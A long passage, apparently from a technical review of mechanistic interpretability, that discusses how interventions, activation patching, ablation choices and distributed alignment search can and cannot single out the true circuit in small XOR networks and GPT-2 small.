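If two candidate subcircuits have passed every test so far, the next test should be an intervention for which their predictions differ. With many candidates, a researcher can pick the intervention whose predicted results divide them most evenly. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a version of this strategy called query by committee, in which differences among the candidates' predictions show where the existing data are not enough to choose between them.

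A Bayesian researcher gives each candidate a probability and picks the intervention that should reduce uncertainty most. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) uses this approach to recover causal networks, measuring uncertainty as entropy. If we give {A}, {B} and {A, B} in the two-pathway network a probability of one third each, the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

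For do(A = 0) on X = 1, {A} predicts 0 and the other two candidates predict 1. The result will be 1 with probability 2/3, which leaves two equally likely candidates and an entropy of 1 bit. Otherwise only {A} remains and the entropy is zero. The expected entropy after the test is therefore 0.67 bits, which is 0.92 bits lower than before.

The network outputs 1, which rules out {A} and raises the probability of each of the other two candidates to one half. At the start, do(B = 1) on X = 0 would have been just as informative, but now it can't separate the remaining candidates because both predict 1. The better choice is do(A = 1) on X = 0, where {B} predicts 0 and {A, B} predicts 1. The network outputs 1, so {A, B} is the only candidate left.

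No single intervention could have ruled out both {A} and {B}. The network outputs 1 exactly when {A} or {B} predicts 1, so at least one of them is right every time. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a general lower limit on the number of interventions needed. If the allowed interventions can divide the candidates into C groups and each intervention gives a yes-or-no answer, any method needs at least log₂ C interventions, rounded up, in the worst case.

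How informative an intervention is depends on the value it sets as well as the node it changes. For example, do(A = 1) is informative when X is 0 but useless when X is 1. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) notes that earlier methods for learning causal structure focused on which variable to change, and proposes a way to choose the value too.

Khanzadeh and colleagues repeatedly find an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, run it on the real system, and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly. They stop when the remaining candidates agree on every allowed intervention up to a set size. Several candidates may remain, but if one of the original candidates was correct, all those remaining are guaranteed to predict the results of these interventions correctly.

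They tested the procedure on 18 networks that classified images of three coloured digits. In the images available beforehand, every large digit was close to red and every small one close to green, so the outputs didn't show whether a network relied on shape or colour. The procedure recoloured and swapped digits, and reached its guarantee after an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Random testing with the same stopping rule needed about eight times as many.

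The guarantee fails if every candidate is wrong. Suppose a researcher considers only {A} and {B} for the two-pathway network and starts with do(A = 0) on X = 1. The result rules out {A}, and the procedure stops with {B}, which is also wrong. Starting with do(A = 1) on X = 0 would have left {A} instead. Khanzadeh and colleagues deliberately produced the same kind of failure with three networks that bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied. When the allowed interventions included setting that unit directly, 97% of the runs at the largest range ended with a false guarantee. The candidates all gave the same predictions for the unit, so looking for interventions on which their predictions differed gave no reason to test it.

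Adding randomly chosen interventions can expose these false guarantees. Twenty of them exposed 69%. If a surviving candidate is wrong on a share ρ of the interventions, ln(1/β)/ρ random tests will catch it with a probability of at least 1 − β. The circuit {B} is wrong in a quarter of the cases in the table, so 12 tests give a 95% chance of catching it. A candidate that is wrong once in a thousand cases requires about 3,000 tests for the same chance.

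### Why large networks are harder

The two-pathway example is easy because we know where the pathways are. In a large network, researchers first have to find them, and some effects appear only when a whole set of components changes together. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. The name task has eleven main and backup heads, and there are more than 9 quadrillion possible sets of that size.

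A clever search can skip most of these sets, but no known method is fast in every case. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether any intervention within a cost limit separates two candidates is NP-complete, even for simple true-or-false models. Limiting how many variables an intervention may change makes the problem manageable, but a limit that is too low can exclude the only interventions that would separate the candidates.

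Redundant pathways may also depend on context, so an intervention that separates two candidates on one prompt may not do so on another. For this reason, *The Dead Salmons* describes finding a suitable family of interventions for larger networks as an open problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues avoided part of the difficulty by building networks with a single internal unit for each digit. A language model may spread the same information over many neurons, so researchers would first have to learn which combination of activations to change. Gong and colleagues' method shortens the search for backups, but it needs to be given the main circuit first.

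## What happened when interventions were tried on rival subcircuits of one small network?

Ian Rios, an independent AI safety researcher, trained a network with only a few nodes, listed all its subcircuits, and tested interventions as a way to choose between those that gave the same outputs. The results appeared in early 2026 in *Which Circuit is it?*, a four-part series on the forum LessWrong, produced in collaboration with Groundless, a group that runs research tracks with the AI Safety Camp.

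### The network and its candidates

The series describes a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two nodes each, and one output logit. Each hidden node passes its sum through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Rios trained the network on XOR, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the 0s and 1s.

Rios's experiment follows the exhaustive count by Méloux and colleagues but uses a different training objective. Theirs set the threshold between "no" and "yes" at 0.5 and encouraged activations to stay between 0 and 1, which suited their attempt to read nodes as logic gates. Rios wanted to know only which subcircuit was responsible, and used an objective that sets the threshold at zero and pushes the logit far above or below it.

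Several sets of nodes gave the right answer on all four ordinary inputs, and many of these sets weren't contained in one another. Each set also worked with several different choices of connections. Picking the version with the fewest connections didn't identify a single one, because some versions had the same number of connections in different places. Rios therefore postponed choosing between connections and represented each set by its most complete version. The two leading candidates were #34 and #44.

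These labels don't fit the description of the network very well. There are only nine ways to keep at least one node per layer if each hidden layer has two nodes, and 49 if each has three. Either the numbering follows some other scheme or the network was wider than the text says, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to find out which.

### A tie on outputs

Rios first compared the subcircuits with the full network on noisy inputs. Each subcircuit sometimes disagreed with the network, and which of the top two matched it better depended on the measure. For inputs near (0, 0), the logits of #44 looked closer to the network's, but #34 gave the same yes-or-no answer as the network more often.

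The next test rescaled the inputs, for example by turning (0, 1) into (0, 10). The answer should still be yes, because only one input is high. Neither subcircuit was clearly better on these inputs either.

The tie between #34 and #44 is not exact, unlike the one between nodes B and D in the four-node network. They produce different logits, but there was no reason to care more about one difference than another. Testing a wider range of inputs would reveal more differences without supplying that reason. Rios makes the related point that any range we test could always be extended further.

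The ranking also depended on how the network was trained. When Rios trained a second network with almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.001), the leading subcircuits were now #44, which did better under noise, and #47, which did better on rescaled inputs. This network had learned the four ordinary inputs, but training had barely constrained its answers on other inputs, and there its subcircuits behaved very differently from one another.

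Some subcircuits of the second network computed XOR more accurately than the full network on certain noisy inputs. This counts against them as explanations, because a faithful subcircuit has to give the network's answer even when the network is wrong. The same problem affects the rescaled inputs, where the expected answer comes from the ideal XOR rule rather than from the network.

Rios suggests that output comparisons are more reliable when the full network stays close to the ideal rule. The subcircuits of the network trained with more noise followed the ideal boundary between yes and no fairly closely. But this pattern comes from two networks, and Rios presents it as suggestive. Training applies noise to the full network and doesn't require a subcircuit to respond to noise in the same way when it runs alone.

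### Four kinds of intervention

The third post describes interventions on single nodes of the first network, both inside and outside the subcircuit. Rios made the working assumption that each node in the subcircuit corresponded to the same node in the network.

The new values were either close to the node's values on the four ordinary inputs or far outside that range. This gave four conditions.

| Node | New value | What should happen | What happened |
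|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Normal | Both outputs change in the same way | #34 followed the network slightly better than #44 |
| Kept | Extreme | Both outputs change in the same way | Most subcircuits passed |
| Left out | Normal | The network's output barely changes | #34 and #44 both passed |
| Left out | Extreme | The network's output barely changes | All subcircuits failed |

Setting kept nodes to extreme values probably made the test too easy, because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. Suppose a later node computes tanh(2a + r), where a is the value we set and r comes from other nodes. Some of those nodes are missing from the subcircuit, so r might be 0.5 in the network and −0.5 in the subcircuit. If a is 0.1, the later node outputs 0.60 in the network and −0.29 in the subcircuit. If a is 5, it outputs almost exactly 1 in both.

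Nodes in the last hidden layer feed the logit directly, without another tanh. But the node we set has the same weight in both models, so a large enough value outweighs everything else and makes both give the same answer. Rios notes that the result might change with functions other than tanh. With max(0, x), large positive values don't flatten out, so the differences between subcircuits could remain.

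Extreme values at the excluded nodes made the test too hard. Suppose an excluded node feeds into the logit with a weight of only 0.1, and the logit is 2. Within its natural range of −1 to 1, the node can move the logit by at most 0.2. Setting it to −30 lowers the logit by about 3 and reverses the answer. An extreme enough value can do this through any nonzero weight, so a subcircuit that leaves out a node in the last layer will almost always fail. This doesn't settle whether an explanation should have to cover such edits.

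Rios then averaged the four scores with equal weight, which put #34 ahead. Nearly all of that lead must come from the test with normal values at kept nodes, the only one where the two candidates clearly differed. If #34 led by four percentage points there and tied elsewhere, its average lead would be one point. Equal weighting also makes extreme values count as much as normal ones, and excluded nodes as much as kept ones. The series gives no reason for this weighting, and Rios calls the averaging naive and the gap too small to be convincing.

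The failures with extreme values led Rios to a broader concern that the line between a subcircuit and the rest of the network is only an assumption. For example, a circuit for refusing harmful requests might be vulnerable to a small hardware error elsewhere in the model. Research cited in the series found that rounding differences between machines could change a reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%.

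The toy experiment gives this concern little support. Normal-sized changes to excluded nodes had little effect, and rounding errors are usually far smaller. The 9% figure is also weak evidence for it, because rounding affects nodes both inside and outside a circuit. The figure shows that small errors can add up over a long chain of reasoning, but not that they enter a circuit from outside.

### Swapping the whole subcircuit

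In the fourth post, Rios stopped editing single nodes and treated each subcircuit as one component, with the rest of the network as its environment. Rios computed four scores by patching activations between a clean run, whose output is the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted run on a different input.

| Score | Starting run | Values copied in | Result that favours the subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|
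| Sufficiency | Corrupted | The subcircuit's clean values | The clean output returns |
| Necessity | Clean | The subcircuit's corrupted values | The clean output disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted | The environment's clean values | The clean output does not return |
| Independence | Clean | The environment's corrupted values | The clean output remains |

On the four ordinary inputs, several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only subcircuit #34 scored highest on completeness, and it also scored highest on independence. Rios therefore judged it clearly the best set of nodes.

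It may seem strange that sufficiency and independence gave different results, since both combine a clean subcircuit with a corrupted environment. The scores can differ because the nodes that nobody overwrites still respond to the ones that somebody does. A network with one input, X, which is either −1 or 1, illustrates this:

U = X

V = X

W = the sign of U + 2V

The output is W. The subcircuit {U, W} gives the right output with V set to 0, and {V, W} gives the right output with U set to 0, so the two perform equally well on ordinary inputs. The clean input is 1 and the corrupted input is −1.

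| Score | Test of {U, W} | Output | Test of {V, W} | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | X = −1, set U and W to 1 | 1, pass | X = −1, set V and W to 1 | 1, pass |
| Necessity | X = 1, set U and W to −1 | −1, pass | X = 1, set V and W to −1 | −1, pass |
| Completeness | X = −1, set V to 1 | 1, fail | X = −1, set U to 1 | −1, pass |
| Independence | X = 1, set V to −1 | −1, fail | X = 1, set U to −1 | 1, pass |

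Neither subcircuit could have failed the sufficiency or necessity tests, because those tests overwrite W, which is the output. The completeness and independence tests let W respond, and W follows V when U and V disagree. These two tests therefore favour {V, W}, which contains the stronger of the two pathways.

Something similar probably happened in the XOR network. Overwriting a whole subcircuit fixes its nodes in the last hidden layer, which feed the logit directly, so the output can go wrong only through nodes in that layer that the subcircuit leaves out. Overwriting the environment is a harder test because the subcircuit has to keep working while it receives the wrong signals from outside.

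The two scores that favoured #34 may be a single piece of evidence. In the example, the completeness test of {U, W} runs the network on −1 with V set to 1, and {U, W} passes if the output isn't 1. If we swap the two inputs, so that −1 is clean and 1 is corrupted, the independence test uses the same run, and {U, W} passes if the output is −1, which is the same requirement.

If a researcher uses every pair of inputs with opposite answers in both directions, completeness must therefore have the same average as independence, and sufficiency the same average as necessity. This holds for yes-or-no scoring, and also for the recovery formula given earlier if disruption is defined as one minus recovery. XOR has two inputs with the answer yes and two with the answer no, which makes eight ordered pairs, so the evidence for #34 would come from eight runs per candidate on this design.

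### Why the connections stayed tied

Rios then compared versions of #34 that kept different connections and found that all had the same four scores. Rios concludes that methods based on activations may have reached a limit, and proposes studying the network's weights instead.

A simpler explanation is that these scores ignore the subcircuit's connections. They come from copying node values into the full network, where every connection stays in place. Two versions with the same nodes involve the same copies and runs, so they must get the same scores even if their connections differ.

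Intervening on a single connection could distinguish versions of the subcircuit with and without it. In the network with U, V and W, the sum inside W is 3 when X is 1. If we change only the value W receives from U, from 1 to −1, the sum drops to 1. A version of the subcircuit with that connection predicts the drop, and a version without it predicts no change. The output is 1 whether the sum is 3 or 1, so a researcher would have to compare the sums or combine this edit with another.

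Single-node interventions could also help, because they involve running the subcircuit with only the connections it keeps. But Rios had compared the node sets using only their most complete versions. The tie is therefore good evidence against using these four scores to choose connections, but weak evidence that activation methods in general are limited.

### What the result is worth

Rios chose a tiny network because a method that fails even once in an easy setting can't be trusted in a large model. This reasoning supports the negative results well, since one network is enough to show that comparing outputs can fail to single out one subcircuit. But it takes more than one network to show that swapping whole subcircuits is generally better than editing single nodes for choosing between them. Another network trained on the same task might give a different ranking, as the one trained with almost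 no noise did on the output tests.

Nobody can check whether #34 is the right subcircuit, because the known truth in this experiment is the XOR function, which defines what the network should compute but not which nodes compute it. The training data would have been the same whether the network relied on #34, #44 or all its nodes together.

The full network is one of its own subcircuits, and it would pass all four intervention conditions and get perfect patching scores because there is nothing outside it. Preferring #34 therefore means giving up some faithfulness for a smaller explanation. The series doesn't say how much loss is acceptable, and a stricter standard might leave the full network as the only candidate.

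A stronger experiment would use networks whose circuits are known in advance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) includes circuits hard-coded into a model as a check on its tests. Researchers could also train a network to use a chosen set of nodes. The training would have to suppress the influence of the other nodes, because otherwise they can still affect the output and the chosen nodes are not the whole circuit. With a known circuit, researchers could count how often each test identifies it and how often the test ranks a rival higher.

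They would also need many networks. The small networks in *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* differ in architecture, training and task. Researchers could vary these too, to check whether any ranking of the tests holds beyond one tanh network. They should choose the weights for the four conditions before seeing the results and report each condition separately. They should also build some networks with two working pathways, because a test that always picks one pathway would be wrong about those networks.

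## Which interventions are a fair test of a circuit?

In Rios's XOR network, every subcircuit failed when the nodes it left out took extreme values. Whether such a failure should count against a circuit depends on what we claim about those nodes in the explanation. It also depends on whether we can learn how a network normally works from an edit that takes it outside its usual range.

### Do the nodes outside the circuit have to be inert?

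A circuit explanation can make three claims about the rest of the network:

- Sufficiency: the circuit gives the network's output when everything else is ablated.
- Inertness on ordinary inputs: the output stays the same if the outside nodes take the values they have on other ordinary inputs.
- Strict inertness: the output stays the same whatever values the outside nodes take.

A small network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows that the first two can hold while the third fails. It copies a number x through three hidden nodes:

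h₁ = x

h₂ = 0

h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The circuit {h₃} is sufficient, because y still equals x when h₁ and h₂ are set to zero. h₁ and h₂ are also inert on ordinary inputs, because swapping in their values from another input changes only h₁, which has no connection to the output. But setting h₂ to 1 adds 2 to the output, so the two nodes aren't strictly inert.

Sufficiency can also hold without either kind of inertness. In the four-node XOR network, the circuit of A, B and C works when D is set to zero, but setting D to 1, its other ordinary value, can change the answer.

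The first two claims are enough to explain how the copying network handles its inputs, since h₂ is zero on every input. Strict inertness is a claim about what would happen if someone edited h₂. As Rios's extreme edits showed, requiring it is usually too strict to help choose between circuits.

Hadad and colleagues define a standard close to the second claim but stronger than a test on samples. They call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the network's output for every combination of values that the outside nodes can take over a continuous region of inputs. To prove that a circuit meets this standard, they give a verifier two linked copies of the network with separate inputs. One input goes to the circuit, and the other determines the values of the outside nodes. The circuit {h₃} meets the standard for any region, because h₂ is zero throughout.

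### Three tests on published circuits

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned some of these ideas into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They applied the tests to two circuits hard-coded into small models and four that researchers had found in trained models. Two of those four, the circuits for the name task and the "greater-than" task, come from GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model completes a phrase like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two come from toy language models. The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

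The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on an example. With the tolerance Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit should outperform the model on 40% to 60% of examples. The name circuit did so on 24%, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%, so all four failed.

In the independence test, researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's score on each example still tracks the full model's score. If it does, the circuit fails, because the nodes outside it still carry information about the task. Only the induction circuit passed. In the earlier network where Y is "A or B", the circuit {A} would fail because B alone still gives the right answer.

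The minimality test detects unnecessary connections in a circuit. It compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing one from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing useful. The induction circuit passed, while the name and greater-than circuits failed. About half the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about 20% of those in the name circuit. The result for the docstring circuit is unclear, because it is minimal according to the main text, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections mattered more than the random ones.

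Both hard-coded circuits met all three standards, which suggests that the tests aren't impossibly strict. But a circuit passes equivalence or independence whenever the data don't show a problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a real problem. The tests also don't check strict inertness. The circuit {h₃} would pass all three, even though an edit to h₂ can change the output by any amount.

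A more recent circuit would fail the equivalence test for the opposite reason. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes 189 attention heads that do better alone than the intact model. On prompts with symbols as labels, the margin in favour of the right label was 0.55 in the intact model. It rose to 0.89 when the other heads took values from other inputs and to 0.93 when they took their mean values. The other heads' normal activity therefore lowers the margin, so they aren't inert on ordinary inputs.

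### How a patch can create its own pathway

The copying network also shows how an intervention can give the predicted result by an unexpected route. Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we copy different parts of the hidden layer from the source run into the base run.

| Part copied from the source | h₁, h₂, h₃ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
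| h₁ and h₂ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Copying h₃ changes the output to 5, as we would expect, and copying h₁ and h₂ does nothing. The surprise is the last row, where we copy only part of the information in h₁ and h₂ and the output becomes 5. It happens in four steps:

1. The halfway direction records the sum h₁ + h₂, which is 5 in the source run and 1 in the base run.
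2. To raise the sum by 4 while moving only along this direction, the patch adds 2 to each node.
3. The change to h₁ has no effect, because h₁ isn't connected to the output.
4. The change to h₂ adds 4 to the output, because h₂ has a weight of 2.

Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. The patch uses h₁ to distinguish the inputs and h₂ to change the output. An explanation that located x in the halfway direction would have an IIA of 100%, even though h₃ carries the signal on every ordinary run.

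In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first in the name task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it produces the desired output. The effect of a swap is the percentage by which it reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one. An effect above 100% means the wrong name is usually ahead.

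| What was swapped | Whole component | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Earlier research had found that the MLP contributed little to this task, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly favored the correct name. Swapping only the direction learned inside the MLP nevertheless had a large effect, but most of it vanished when the direction's disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was an illusion. The direction learned in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer adds to, kept most of its effect, and other evidence about the circuit supported it.

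### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look illusory. Their example is the h₃ direction in the copying network. Part of it is disconnected, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they removed that part and patched along the rest, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the patch had only 20% of its full effect.

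The 20% depends on the length of the remaining piece of the direction. A patch along a direction normally uses a unit vector, but Wu and colleagues left the piece shorter. Rescaling it to length one restores h₃'s full effect, so h₃ passes, although they say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse. The halfway direction also passes after rescaling, because the network has a single output and only one direction in the hidden layer affects it. Without rescaling, the halfway direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ keeps. Either way, the check can't identify the genuine direction in this network. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the output has 768 dimensions and the remaining pieces can differ.

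Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a 50% fall in the right name's lead can be trivial, for example if its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But Makelov and colleagues report an average lead of about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is typically around 1.6 logits. Three components with effects of that size could together change the answer. The objection is stronger against Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

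More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues dispute the word "illusion". They hold that these effects are facts about the network, and that the network can be described in more than one way. If we replace h₁ and h₂ with their sum and their difference, the copying network has three pathways, none of them dormant, which contribute x, −x and x to the output. The first two normally cancel, but the halfway patch changes the first without changing the second.

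Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their toy network depend on the choice of coordinates, but they find it implausible that so many MLP layers in real models contain two pathways that represent the same thing and cancel exactly. Both sides agree about what the patch does to the output. The halfway direction works as well as h₃ for steering the network. But it misleads someone who asks which part of the hidden layer carries x to the output, since copying all of h₁ and h₂ has no effect.

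### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn that last comparison into a general check. Copying the whole state at one place in a model involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. If a learned direction at the same place has a larger effect, they attribute the excess to the objective used to train the direction.

They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. The effects add up exactly in the copying network, where patching the halfway direction adds 4 to the output, patching the perpendicular direction (h₁ minus h₂) subtracts 4, and copying both nodes changes nothing.

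Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two kinds of patch at 18,221 places in six language models of up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of these places, patching directions learned by DAS with its usual objective had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with another part of the same layer. Most of those changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect.

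They recommend reporting the effects of patching both the learned direction and the whole state. If patching the whole state at some location has no effect, they advise against treating the learned direction's effect as evidence that the network uses that location. By this standard, the MLP direction in GPT-2 is suspect, because patching it has an effect of 46.7%, compared with −8% for the whole state. But the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole state. The check can also miss an illusion. The halfway patch adds 4 to the output, the same as copying the entire hidden layer, so its effect looks too large only when we compare it with that of h₁ and h₂ alone. The size of an effect is therefore useful evidence about a direction, but it can't establish where a variable is stored.

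### How often do interventions leave the usual range?

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), moved activations away from the values a model normally produces. Even swapping single nodes between ordinary runs eventually does this, because values that are each normal can form a combination the model wouldn't normally produce.

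If an unusual change to a network's state doesn't affect anything downstream, it is harmless to claims about what the downstream part computes. Grant and colleagues call a change pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. In one of their examples, a small network classifies inputs as A or B, and a patch adds the average difference between the two classes to the B inputs. The network then classifies both B inputs as A, as a researcher would hope. But it classifies one of them as A only through a node that is inactive on every ordinary input, so the result is weak evidence of how the network recognises A.

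A patch can also look safe in one context and fail in another. When Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third class, C, and an extra context value, the network classified the same patched input as A when that value was below 0.75 and as C when it was above. Without the patch, the network would have produced C only if the context value exceeded 1. So they advise researchers to report how far an intervention moves activations and to try it in several contexts.

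They also tried to prevent the problem by training DAS to keep patched activations close to natural ones that have the same values of the algorithm's variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the distance between patched and natural activations without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, directions trained only for closeness transferred better to classes they hadn't been trained on. A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

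### Zero, mean or another input?

The choice of ablation raises the same issue, and no option is natural in every network. For B in the three-node XOR network, zero is an ordinary value but the mean isn't. A node that is always active would have the opposite problem. Resampling uses real values, but from a different input, so they may not fit the rest of the current run.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of ablation matters. They replaced some components of published circuits to make rivals of the same size. They scored every circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's under each kind of ablation. On separate prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the right kind of answer, which for most tasks meant the full model's own answer. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better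 score does worse on those prompts.

| Circuits compared | Misranked under resampling | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task, published circuit and a rival | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| Name task, two rivals | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than, published circuit and a rival | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |
| Greater-than, two rivals | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Four tasks, circuits from automated discovery | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |

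On the greater-than task, zero ablation did no better than chance at ranking pairs of rival circuits. When it ranked the wrong circuit higher, that circuit was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. In comparisons with the published name circuit, however, zero ablation did much better than mean ablation. The low figures for resampling are less impressive than they look, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to measure performance on the separate prompts, which gives it an advantage over the other two methods.

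To find out why worse circuits can score higher, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the intact model's values on some of the connections outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 originally scored with resampling ablation. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the connection groups was enough. The search could try up to 50 combinations per pair, which made a reversal easier to find, but a reversal counted only if it also held on new prompts. The result suggests that a circuit's score depends partly on how well its nodes work when they receive mismatched signals from outside the circuit.

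The choice of replacement values can also affect tests of necessity. Shi and colleagues found that when these values came from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit, for both the name and greater-than circuits. This didn't happen with zero ablation.

### Matching the test to its purpose

If the aim is to explain how a network normally works, there is a good case for using only values that occur on real inputs. Ignoring h₂ shouldn't count against an explanation of the copying network. But the rule has to apply to individual values rather than to the whole internal state. If the whole state must match one that an ordinary input produces, every allowed edit turns one ordinary run into another, and the test becomes output matching again. Much of the evidence for the XOR algorithm came from putting A and B in combinations that no input produces.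 A sensible compromise is to use real values, say which combinations are new, and compare learned directions with the whole state.

Someone who plans to edit a model needs separate results for a range of edit strengths, especially those they intend to use. Grant and colleagues note that some published experiments multiply activations by as much as 15. An explanation that is accurate for small changes may be useless at that strength, and a single average over weak and strong edits would hide this, as the swap rates in Asiaee's experiments showed. An edit that works through a normally dormant pathway may be acceptable for this purpose if it also works in other contexts.

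Deliberate stress tests suit an auditor who wants to know whether a model could misbehave in unusual conditions. Dormant pathways are worth finding here, because a node that is inactive on the test prompts may become active on others. The auditor still has to decide which conditions are possible. In the copying network, for example, no input can activate h₂, so it matters only if someone can change the network's activations or weights. If the auditor is concerned only with inputs, a proof like Hadad and colleagues' is more useful than setting nodes outside the circuit to arbitrary extremes, because it covers every value those nodes can reach within the chosen region. Verifiers can't yet handle large language models, so an auditor has to search for inputs that cause misbehavior, and failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist.

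## Can an explanation pass the intervention tests and still be wrong?

The small XOR network with 85 perfect circuits also shows how much interchange interventions leave open. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two algorithms for XOR:

- (x₁ or x₂) and not (x₁ and x₂)
- (x₁ and not x₂) or (x₂ and not x₁)

They then tested every set of nodes as a possible location for each algorithm's inner variables. They found 159 alignments with a perfect IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

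The first algorithm computes whether both inputs are 1, and the second never does. Two different explanations of what the middle of this network computes therefore get perfect scores, and there are many more explanations of where the computation happens.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained on various logic gates, this time generating the candidate algorithms automatically. Among networks with at least one perfect alignment, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two nodes to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Adding noise to the training inputs made no significant difference.

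Part of the reason is that IIA checks only the output after a swap, which makes it looser than causal abstraction, the theory it comes from. Méloux and colleagues point out that causal abstraction requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving out any component.

### Learning where the network stores a variable

In a language model, researchers can't try every set of nodes. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that produced the learned directions in the previous section, finds a location by training:

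1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation of that layer's activations.
3. Pick a base input and a source input, and run the algorithm with the variable swapped to get a predicted answer.
4. Make the swap in the network by rotating both sets of activations, copying the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotating back and letting the run finish.
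5. Adjust the rotation to make the predicted answer more probable, and repeat with other inputs.

If the rows of a matrix A are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, step 4 amounts to:

h_new = h_base + AᵀA(h_source − h_base)

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher finally measures IIA on pairs of inputs left out of the training.

The researcher never specifies which activations mean "true" and which mean "false". DAS fixes only how the outputs are translated, and a high IIA is then evidence that a suitable state map exists for the inner variable. The researcher is therefore jointly testing the claims that the network computes the variable and that it stores the variable in a form that a rotation can isolate. Using a different class of maps changes the second claim and therefore what the score means.

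A map can even do part of the computation itself. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example based on the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. Their network has two inner nodes:

D₁ = the first pair matches

D₂ = the final answer, computed directly from all four shapes

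The output copies D₂, and D₁ has no effect on anything. The proposed algorithm instead computes M₁ (whether the first pair matches) and M₂ (whether the second pair matches), and answers yes if the two are equal.

To align the two, we read M₁ from D₁, and M₂ from whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, so D₁, D₂, M₁ and M₂ are all true. We swap in a false M₁ from another input and translate back to D₁ and D₂. D₁ becomes false. D₂ also becomes false, because M₂ is still true and D₂ must therefore equal D₁. The answer changes to no, as the algorithm predicts.

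Every other swap works too, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network never compares the two pairs as the algorithm describes. The swap affects the output only because translating back rewrites D₂. This map is short and easy to inspect, but a map learned by a large neural network could do far more rewriting that is hard to detect.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

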